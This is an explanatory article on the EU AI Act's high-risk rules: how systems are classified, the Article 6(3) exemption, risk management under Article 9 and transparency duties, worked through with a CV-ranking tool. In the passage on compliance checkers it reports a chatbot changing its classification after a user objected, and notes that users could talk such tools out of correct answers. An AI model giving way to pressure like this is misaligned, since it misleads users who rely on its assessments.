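# Risk assessment and transparency duties for high-risk AI systems: how they work and why they are hard to carry out

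## The duties, who bears them and when they apply

Risk assessment and transparency duties are legal obligations on organisations that build or use AI systems in areas where a wrong output can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a benefit, or harm their health. A risk assessment duty requires an organisation to work out what harm a system could do, and reduce it, before people depend on the system. A transparency duty requires it to give information about the system to those who use it, supervise it or are affected by its results. New York City, Canada and South Korea, among others, have such duties. The most extensive set is in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

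One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision. This makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes heavy duties for high-risk systems. It requires disclosure for a third group, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest, which is most AI, largely unregulated. Nearly all of the assessment duties apply to high-risk systems.

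### Product safety joined to impact assessment

The high-risk rules draw on two older traditions, product safety law and impact assessment. Product safety law supplies the structure. Under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for regulating goods such as toys, the law sets essential requirements and the manufacturer tests the product against them, sometimes with an outside body. The manufacturer then declares that the product conforms, attaches the CE mark and may sell it anywhere in the EU. Impact assessment, familiar from environmental and data protection law, starts from an action instead of a product. Before acting, an organisation asks whom the action could harm and how.

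*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how the Act came to combine product regulation with fundamental rights. The Commission modelled its proposal on the existing product framework, which already had established rules on accountability. References to fundamental rights then supplemented, and in places replaced, references to ethical principles. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that joining the two traditions may not work unless lawmakers allow for how differently each is built. The 2023 version of their paper named three sources of trouble: the pacing problem (technology moves faster than rules), a mismatch between means and ends, and path dependence (institutions keep working the way they were set up). *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, classes the Act as a product conformity regulation in both structure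 and logic, and discusses whether such a law can protect human rights.

Article 3 of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition suits a product like a circular saw, because an engineer can estimate how often the guard will fail and how bad the injury will be, then improve the guard until the remaining danger is tolerable. It is harder to apply to discrimination. There is no agreed scale for how severe it is to lose a job opportunity because of a disability, and equality law does not normally treat a small amount of discrimination as tolerable. Yet Article 9 requires the provider to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after countermeasures, to a level "judged to be acceptable". For most systems that are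 high-risk because of their use, the provider makes that judgement without any outside check before sale.

A kettle with a faulty thermostat is dangerous in any kitchen, but the harm from an AI system can depend on how it is used. Software that ranks job applicants may work fairly for one vacancy and badly for another, depending on who applies, what the recruiter asked for and how far down the list anyone reads. Article 9(3) confines the provider's risk process to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, so much of the harm that comes from how an employer uses the list falls outside it. The Act addresses this harm through a separate impact assessment under Article 27, which only some of the organisations using these systems have to make.

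The product model still has considerable advantages over the main alternative, which is to let people sue after the event. Applicants seldom know that software ranked them low, so few would know to sue. Product rules require the firm best able to test the system to do so before the system is used to rank applicants. However, these rules are better at catching defective tools than unfair uses of sound ones.

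### Roles and high-risk systems

Suppose a company builds a CV-ranking tool on another firm's large language model and sells it to a city council, whose recruiters use the ranking to shortlist job applicants. The company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The firm that supplies the language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into other firms' systems. That firm has separate duties under another chapter of the Act.

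A tool's intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider assesses and tests the tool mainly for that use, so its own description sets the scope of its work. If the provider advertises the tool in a brochure for ranking nurses as well as office clerks, ranking nurses becomes part of the intended purpose, even if the engineers tested the tool only on clerks.

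A system becomes high-risk by one of two routes. Under Article 6(1) it is itself a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale. Toys and medical devices are examples of such products in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. Under Article 6(2) a system is high-risk because of what people use it for. The list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives in full, has eight areas:

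- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Act lists particular uses, and only those count as high-risk. Credit scoring is listed, for instance, but software that detects financial fraud is not. Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task.

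Point 4(a) of the list covers recruitment systems, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, treats an automated matching and ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database is exempt. The council's tool ranks people, so it is high-risk.

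Under Article 25, the council would become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it. The same would happen if its staff repurposed a general-purpose chatbot, not classified as high-risk, to rank applicants. A council that did this to avoid the cost of a specialist product could have many more obligations than one that bought the product.

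### What each party has to do

| Duty | Article | Who bears it | Core requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Provider | Identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| Data | 10 | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; look for bias and correct it |
| Documentation and logs | 11, 12 | Provider | Write a technical file before sale; build in automatic recording of events |
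| Information for deployers | 13 | Provider | Supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| Human oversight | 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Provider | Reach an appropriate level, resist errors and attacks, and declare the accuracy figures |
| Proper use | 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs and tell the people affected |
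| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | Certain deployers, mainly public bodies | Before first use, describe who may suffer harm, how, and what will happen if they do |
| Registration | 49 | Provider; deployers that are public authorities | Enter the system, or its use, in an EU database |
| Explanation | 86 | Deployer | Explain an individual decision to the person affected |

The company that sells the ranking tool has the duties listed in the provider's rows. It must also have a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the tool meets the requirements. Under Article 43, providers of employment systems carry out this assessment internally. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the paperwork for ten years. These duties would apply even if the company were based outside the EU, because the Act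 covers any provider that places a system on the EU market.

The tool's provider cannot do all this alone, because it did not train the language model. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give firms building on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Article 25(4) also requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the tool's provider needs.

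The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the council's everyday obligations. The council must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for systems on the market. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system.

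As a public authority, the council must also complete the Article 27 assessment, send the results to the market surveillance authority and register its use of the tool. If the provider has not registered the tool, the council may not use it. A supermarket chain using the same software on the same kind of applicant would not have to do the assessment or register its use. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, although they do much of the hiring.

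Breaching most of the duties can lead to fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's reference copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

Article 50 contains separate transparency duties that are easily confused with the high-risk rules. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some published AI-written text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. These duties apply to systems because of what they do, whatever their risk level. If the council put a chatbot on its careers page to answer questions about vacancies, visitors would have to know that it was a machine, but nobody would have to assess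 its effect on fundamental rights. The duty to notify applicants about the ranking tool comes from Article 26.

### Three audiences for transparency

"Transparency" in the high-risk rules covers information for three audiences, and what serves one of them may be useless to another.

Deployers need to know how to use a system's output. A recruiter looking at a score of 72 has to know what the number measures, how often the tool is wrong, which groups it performs worse for, and when to disregard the score. Article 13 covers this through the instructions for use. Although its heading refers to transparency in general, the article gives applicants no right to see those instructions.

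A market surveillance authority must be able to check the provider's account against design choices, test results and records of operation. Under Articles 11, 12 and 21, it can do so using the technical file and, on reasoned request, the logs. The authority must keep what it receives confidential, so the file can include trade secrets that a provider would not publish.

Affected people need to know that a system played a part in the decision and how it affected the result. Article 26 provides the notice and Article 86 the explanation. A rejected applicant wants to know why her own application ranked low, so an overall accuracy figure is of little use to her. A regulator checking whether the tool marks women down across thousands of applications would learn little from her explanation. A provider could therefore write excellent instructions and keep a complete technical file while the applicant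 learns almost nothing.

### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new ones:

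- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I

The deployer duties follow the same two dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Article 50 duties follow a separate timetable and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *digital omnibus on ai*. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

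According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Replacing the language model that a ranking tool runs on could well qualify.

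Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. If the company put its tool on the market in early 2027 and left it unchanged, the council could use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties applied. A private employer using the same version might never have to meet them. Data protection law applies to both the council and the employer throughout.

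## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and it must do so before the system goes on sale. No authority confirms the answer in advance. The test in Article 6 comes down to four questions:

1. Is the product an AI system at all?
2. Does it fall under Annex I or Annex III?
3. If it falls under Annex III, does it meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
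4. If so, does it also profile people, which cancels the exemption?

A provider that claims the exemption must then document and register its claim.

The fullest official guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. It was originally due on 2 February, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) listed a different Commission draft in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but still no final classification guidelines.

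Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably follow it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. A provider that disagrees with the Commission should therefore document its reasons.

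### Is it an AI system?

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. It may or may not adapt after deployment. A CV-ranking tool built on a large language model meets this definition, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience does not, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote.

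Simple statistical models are harder to place. Logistic regression, which statisticians have used for decades, estimates the probability *p* of an outcome from a weighted sum of facts about a person:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

In recruitment, the *x* values might be an applicant's years of experience and test score, and *p* the chance that a recruiter would invite her to interview. A computer finds the weights, the *b* values, from past cases, and the model is then a fixed formula.

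One argument for treating such a model as AI is that its weights come from data, so the system has inferred how to score people instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Wrongly rejecting an applicant also does just as much harm when the model is simple. Others may object that anyone could do the calculation by hand and inspect every weight, so the Act's heavier duties would add cost to a familiar method and reveal little.

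The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, from February 2025, have not settled whether a simple model such as logistic regression counts as AI. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observe in *Self-Service or Not?* that the guidelines class machine-learning approaches as AI but exclude some systems for their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". The guidelines do not define "limited capacity". Textbooks usually present logistic regression as machine learning, but it has about as little capacity as any method they cover, so it could fall under either the rule or the exclusion. The guidelines do mention logistic regression as falling outside the definition, but in a passage about mathematical optimisation, so it is arguable whether this covers a model that scores people.

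Article 3(1) sets no minimum level of complexity, which favours counting simple systems as AI systems. But a company selling a regression-based CV scorer could cite an official text if it decided that the Act did not apply to it. On that reading, it would have no duties under the Act and would not need an exemption.

### Intended purpose and the two annexes

The next question depends on the system's intended purpose, regardless of what customers later do with it. This could tempt a provider to describe its product vaguely, which the European Commission tries to prevent in the draft. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

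Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other material promotes that use. Suppose a firm sells an AI office assistant whose terms forbid use in recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant to pick the five best CVs. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is high-risk.

This closes a loophole, but it is probably one of the more contestable parts of the draft. The Act separates reasonably foreseeable misuse from intended purpose, whereas the draft comes close to treating any foreseeable use that a provider did not rule out as intended. Taken literally, this could make many general-purpose assistants high-risk until their providers rewrote their sales material.

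To check a system against Annex I, the provider has to know each product law listed there and when it requires an outside assessment. Schnitzer and colleagues counted 20 such laws and found that the AI Act defines "safety component" differently from some of them, including the EU's Machinery Regulation. An engineer who knows the machinery rules well could therefore misclassify a system without realizing it. Systems that are high-risk under Annex I cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption.

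For Annex III, the provider compares the system's intended purpose with the listed uses. The European Commission reads the recruitment entry broadly, to include tools that appreciably influence the process, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if they do not determine who gets the job. However, software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the category if only the jobseeker sees the results, even though the technique may be almost identical to ranking jobseekers for an employer.

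The council's tool stays in the category even though recruiters can override its ranking because, on the Commission's reading, a human decision-maker does not change what the tool is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if adding oversight made a system stop being high-risk. How people use the output can matter at the exemption stage, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

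### The Article 6(3) exemption

The exemption exists because Annex III also covers software that has little effect on decisions. A program that schedules interviews is part of recruitment, but it does not influence who gets the job. Article 6(3) lists four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one to qualify for the exemption. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
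|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person assessing them |
| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and proposing a substantially different one |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Auditing past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
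| (d) Prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer references to the relevant law | Recommending a decision on the case |

A provider whose system meets a condition for exemption does not have to prove separately that the system is harmless. But the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of their aim, which is to exempt systems that do not materially influence a decision.

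A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts. If several modules together influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as a single system, even if one module would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour, a definition the Act takes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting or judging something about them is. The person profiled need not be the job applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from past hiring patterns, which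 could meet condition (c), but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The council's ranking tool fails at both stages. It scores candidates, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and there is no finished human decision for it to improve or audit. Even if the company found a condition that fitted, the tool would still be high-risk because it uses personal data to judge each applicant's suitability, which is profiling. Almost any tool that scores people would fail for the same reason, so the exemption mostly helps clerical software. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that many organisations had looked to Article 6(3) as a way out of high-risk status, and describes the relief it offers as limited.

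A provider that does qualify must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. The file should cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- why it falls under Annex III
- which condition applies, and why
- why the system does not profile anyone

The provider must also register the system in the EU database and show the file to a market surveillance authority on request. After that, none of the high-risk duties apply to the provider or its customers, although data protection law still applies.

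### A version that only reformats CVs

Suppose the company also sells a simpler product that converts each CV into a standard layout. It uses the language model to identify job titles and qualifications, so it is still an AI system. Its purpose is still to process job applications, so it falls within the recruitment category. However, it closely resembles the CV database that the European Commission exempts.

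The draft is inconsistent about the reason. It describes the task as narrow and procedural, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). Elsewhere it gives converting file formats as an example of both (a) and (d), in separate passages. This should not affect the result, since a narrow task done before the assessment can meet both conditions, but the company has to name a condition in its file and would be wise to name both. The reformatter handles personal data without evaluating anyone, so it does not profile.

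The exemption applies only while the product stays this simple. If the model also shortened the CVs, that would involve selecting which experience to omit, which is close to the sorting into "useful" and "less useful" that the Commission rules out. Inferring a label such as "senior" from someone's career would probably be profiling. If the company sold the reformatter as the first stage of its ranking tool, the two would count as one high-risk system.

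The exemption also depends on the kind of task a system performs, however well it performs it. If the reformatter often failed to recognise foreign qualifications, a recruiter who searched the database for a particular degree would miss some applicants who had it. For those applicants, this would have much the same effect as a low ranking, but the high-risk rules would not require anyone to test for the error.

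### How much people disagree

The two CV products are relatively easy to classify. Several studies suggest that many other systems are not.

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. The organisation classified 106 systems from a public library of business examples, using a method it had developed with partner companies for applying the draft rules. It judged 18% to be high-risk, 42% low-risk and one system possibly prohibited. It could not tell whether the remaining 40% were high-risk, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

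The share of unclear systems varied greatly by department. In human resources, nine of the ten systems were high-risk and one was unclear, while in accounting and finance seven of the ten were unclear. One difficulty was whether a company that must by law look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the police. The Commission's 2026 draft answers that an accounting firm doing this acts for itself, so its system is not high-risk as a law enforcement tool. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much uncertainty remains now. The disputes were often about the meaning of ordinary legal words rather than the technology.

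*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final text of the Act to 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. A language model classified the uses, and legal experts then reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, compared with the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission had predicted in 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the study counted each startup by its riskiest use. It also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, so 25.4% is probably too high. The 69 unclassified startups may be more informative than that figure, because public descriptions of their products often left out the details needed to classify them.

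Developers also struggle to classify their own systems, though they know them better than outsiders do. Schnitzer and colleagues built a web questionnaire based on the Act and had 78 employees of one large industrial company try it. The first 11 classified their own systems while researchers watched, and only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own. The other 67 then used it unobserved. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about Annex I. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has found that people describing the same system classified it differently.

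Small firms without a lawyer may turn to a free online compliance checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues found 45 such tools and selected 12 for *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (September 2026). They wrote six scenarios, including one about a provider of CV-screening software, and ran each through the eight questionnaire-based tools, producing 48 reports.

On average, 65% of the sentences in a tool's report contained a hedging word such as "may", ranging from 34% for the most definite tool to 92% for the vaguest. The figure was between 13% and 23% in the comparison texts, although those were mostly scientific writing. Some caution is right when a tool has few facts to go on. Only four of the eight tools told users whether they were providers or deployers, and a "high-risk" label is of limited use without that information.

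Chat-based tools had a different problem. One wrongly called a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly called the system in the same scenario high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another exchange, a chatbot corrected its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but a user might also talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the information users entered made sense. Tao and colleagues did not set a definitive right answer for every report, so they could not calculate an error rate. Their findings are still good reason not to treat a checker's report as evidence of compliance.

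### Evasion and overreach

Critics of self-classification fear that providers will use this uncertainty to avoid the rules. Each company judges its own system, and it saves a great deal of work if it concludes that the system is not high-risk. Tao and colleagues warn that users could leave out facts or rephrase their answers until a checker gives the result they want.

The argument against a broader category is that it would catch software that can hardly hurt anyone. Without the exemption, a program that emails applicants to confirm that their forms have arrived would need a risk management system and a conformity assessment. Uncertainty can also make companies too cautious. The 2023 appliedAI study assumed that firms in doubt would tend to choose the high-risk category, and cited vendors who said customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. If so, a vague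 boundary discourages customers from using harmless tools, in addition to letting harmful ones avoid the requirements.

The Article 6(3) exemption seems less open to abuse in recruitment than some fear. The profiling rule excludes nearly every tool that scores applicants, and a provider that claims the exemption has to register and keep a file. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

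The earlier questions in the test are a more serious weakness. The duties to document and register apply only to a provider that accepts that its system falls under Annex III but claims an exemption. A provider that decides its regression model is not AI, or that its "talent insights" software has nothing to do with selecting candidates, has no such duty. Its system would not appear in the database, and an authority might learn of it only through a complaint or its own investigation. A practical safeguard would be for buyers such as the council to ask for a written classification, whatever its conclusion, before they sign a contract. Requiring every company to register its reasons for being outside Annex III would be unreasonable, since that would cover most software that uses AI.

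## The developer's risk management process

A provider that accepts that its system is high-risk must set up what Article 9 calls a risk management system, which is a documented routine rather than a piece of software. Article 9 is short and leaves most of the method to a technical standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft of that standard, prEN 18228, in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Germany's standards institute, DIN, took comments on the draft until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), so the text may still change.

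### The steps in the loop

The table goes through the process for one possible fault in the council's CV-ranking tool.

| Step | Paragraph of Article 9 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | 2(a) | Notes that the tool may mark down people with gaps in their careers |
| Estimate the risk | 2(b) | Works out how often this happens and how badly it affects them |
| Evaluate it | 2(b) | Compares the estimate with a limit that it set beforehand |
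| Reduce it | 2(d), 5 | Removes employment dates from what the model reads |
| Test | 6 to 8 | Ranks pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap |
| Judge what remains | 5 | Decides whether this risk, and all the risks together, are acceptable |
| Monitor | 2(c) | Collects evidence from customers and starts again if it finds a new risk |

The European Commission's official text of *Article 9* requires the provider to reduce risks in a set order. It must first use design to remove or reduce each risk as far as technically feasible, then apply controls to the risks it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and training. A warning in the manual about career gaps would therefore be a poor response if the company could have kept them out of the model's input. Removing the dates that reveal the gaps might make the ranking less accurate, and Article 9(4) requires the company to consider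 how its measures affect each other.

The company must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it cannot set a pass mark after seeing the results. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if the council used it to select apprentices. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the draft standard explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people.

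Article 9 is less clear about whether the provider must reduce the risks of misuse. The provider has to estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters ignoring an instruction to read beyond the first ten names. But the duty to adopt measures in paragraph 2(d) refers only to risks identified under 2(a), which covers use for the intended purpose. Paragraph 5 refers to the risks in paragraph 2 as a whole, so it is safer for the provider to reduce the risks of both intended use and misuse.

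### Finding the hazards

The draft standard distinguishes between a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. In the CV tool, the hazard might be that the model treats a career gap as a sign of unreliability. In the risk scenario, a woman who took two years off for cancer treatment applies to be a payroll officer. The hazardous situation is that the tool ranks her 140th and the recruiters read only 30 CVs. The harm is that she loses a fair chance of the job. Separating the four helps the company see that it could change the model, the way recruiters use the list, or both.

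*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a hiring example in which the main risk is that a system judges applicants less suitable than they really are. This definition covers both mistakes about individuals and discrimination against groups, but applying it requires someone to be able to find out how suitable the applicants really are.

Article 9 does not list the hazards a provider should look for. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to derive a list from Articles 9 to 15. They split the text into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 (31%) directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data. Another 40, including all 18 in Article 9, concerned processes, and the remaining 20 concerned documents.

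Schnitzer and colleagues compiled 40 risk sources from the raters' notes. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 concern how people interact with the system, and 10 concern technical weaknesses and attacks. Several apply directly to the CV tool. One is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another is self-reinforcing bias, where a system learns from results it helped produce.

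The list is only a minimum. It omits distribution shift, for example, where the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its development data. This omission is serious for recruitment, because each vacancy attracts different people. The list also reflects the views of only four raters, who worked at the same institution and had similar engineering backgrounds. They agreed least often on which requirements concerned AI-specific risks.

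A provider that wants more specific questions could use the toolkit in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Academics and staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo designed it for recruitment tools that run on another firm's language model. It turns the legal requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is about errors that a third-party system could cause. For example, an update by the model's maker could change applicants' scores even though the provider had changed nothing.

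The company could look for discrimination by running simulated applicants through the tool and comparing their scores. It can do this without seeing inside the language model, although a closed model limits what else it can learn. Punzi and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with a simplified example and leave measuring its performance to future work.

### Who decides what is acceptable

After estimating a risk, the provider needs to compare it with criteria for acceptable risk. The draft standard requires the provider to set objective criteria, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management is responsible for setting the policy behind those criteria.

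Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools that each wrongly reject one applicant in 200. One company set its limit at one in 100, so its tool passes, while the other set its limit at one in 1,000 and has to reduce its errors further. Both could be following the standard. An inspector could use the standard to check that each company had a limit, had evidence for it and kept to it, but not to show that one in 100 was too lax. A market surveillance authority could still argue that the risk was unacceptable under Article 9 itself, but neither the Act nor the standard sets a numerical limit that it could cite.

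It makes sense to leave the number out, because the standard covers products as different as medical scanners and exam-marking software, and no single limit would suit them all. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard which supplies some of the draft's terminology, also lets manufacturers set the limit themselves. But makers of medical devices can often draw on clinical data, and an outside body reviews many of their products before sale, while the company selling the CV tool has no such data or review.

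The draft provides one external benchmark, the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice. If most CV tools wrongly rejected one applicant in 1,000, a company would struggle to defend a rate of one in 100. The benchmark is much weaker if all products share a fault, or if nobody publishes error rates.

Lawyers disagree about whether the provider may take cost into account. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the final text dropped that phrase. One interpretation is that a provider may now stop when a further measure would cost more than the harm it would prevent, as in negligence law. This would avoid spending large sums on tiny improvements. But the provider pays for the measure while applicants suffer the harm, so the provider has an incentive to overestimate the cost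 and underestimate the harm. The final text also requires design changes as far as "technically feasible", with no reference to cost.

EU medical-device law expressly provides for weighing risks against benefits to patients. Article 9 has no such wording, so a provider would be unwise to rely on its product's usefulness to justify greater risk.

Whatever limit the company chooses, someone whom the tool rejects because of a disability may still have a claim under equality law.

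### How the unit changes the answer

Many organisations rate risks on a matrix, with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. Suppose the CV tool has a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each applicant, and the company classes this as a serious harm. The council receives 20,000 applications a year, so the tool would wrongly reject about 100 people a year, or about two a week.

Suppose also that the company's matrix treats a likelihood below 1% as rare, 1% to 50% as possible, and anything higher as almost certain. The rating then depends on the unit:

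| Unit | Chance of at least one wrongful rejection | Likelihood | Rating for a serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 0.5% | Rare | Acceptable |
| One vacancy with 100 applicants | 1 − 0.995^100 = 39% | Possible | Reduce further |
| One year with 20,000 applicants | 1 − 0.995^20,000 ≈ 100% | Almost certain | Unacceptable |

The tool is equally harmful in all three rows. The calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often untrue. One badly worded job description could cause the tool to reject dozens of suitable people at once. If errors clustered in this way but the average error rate stayed at 0.5%, any one vacancy would be less likely to have an error, but the yearly total would still be about 100.

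The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that this allows "risk hacking", where a provider picks the interpretation that suits it. The paper recommends estimating the probability in several ways.

For a recruitment tool, the expected number of people harmed each year is probably the most useful figure. The chance of at least one error is close to 100% whether the tool wrongly rejects ten people or 1,000, so it cannot show whether a new version is better. The provider should also add up the expected harm across all its customers. If it sold the tool to ten councils of this size, the total would be about 1,000 people a year.

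### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

In practice, the company would struggle to estimate a figure like 0.5%, because a wrongful rejection usually leaves no record, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can consult decades of accident reports. The council learns how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

Testing helps, but a small test leaves the error rate uncertain. If the company tries the tool on 300 applications and finds no wrongful rejections, the simplest estimate of the error rate is zero. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, estimating risk this way gives providers a reason to collect little data. A more cautious provider would use the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results. After *n* independent tests without an error, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 tests that is 1%, which would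 mean up to 200 people wrongly rejected each year at the council.

Misuse is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how people behave. The draft standard's definition includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. The company can foresee that some hurried recruiters will read only the first ten names, but before the tool is on sale, it has little basis for estimating whether 5% or 50% of them will.

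The way people use the tool also changes. A council that bought it to recruit clerks may start using it for social workers, and applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots. Changes like these could make a risk estimate that was sound before the sale badly wrong a year later.

### Scoring harm to rights

Severity is difficult to assess because it includes harm to fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no other set of standards under the EU's product framework has had to incorporate these rights, and that they are new to the bodies that assess conformity. The draft standard applies the same process to rights as to health and safety. An annex gives guidance on rights, including how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them, but providers do not have to follow it.

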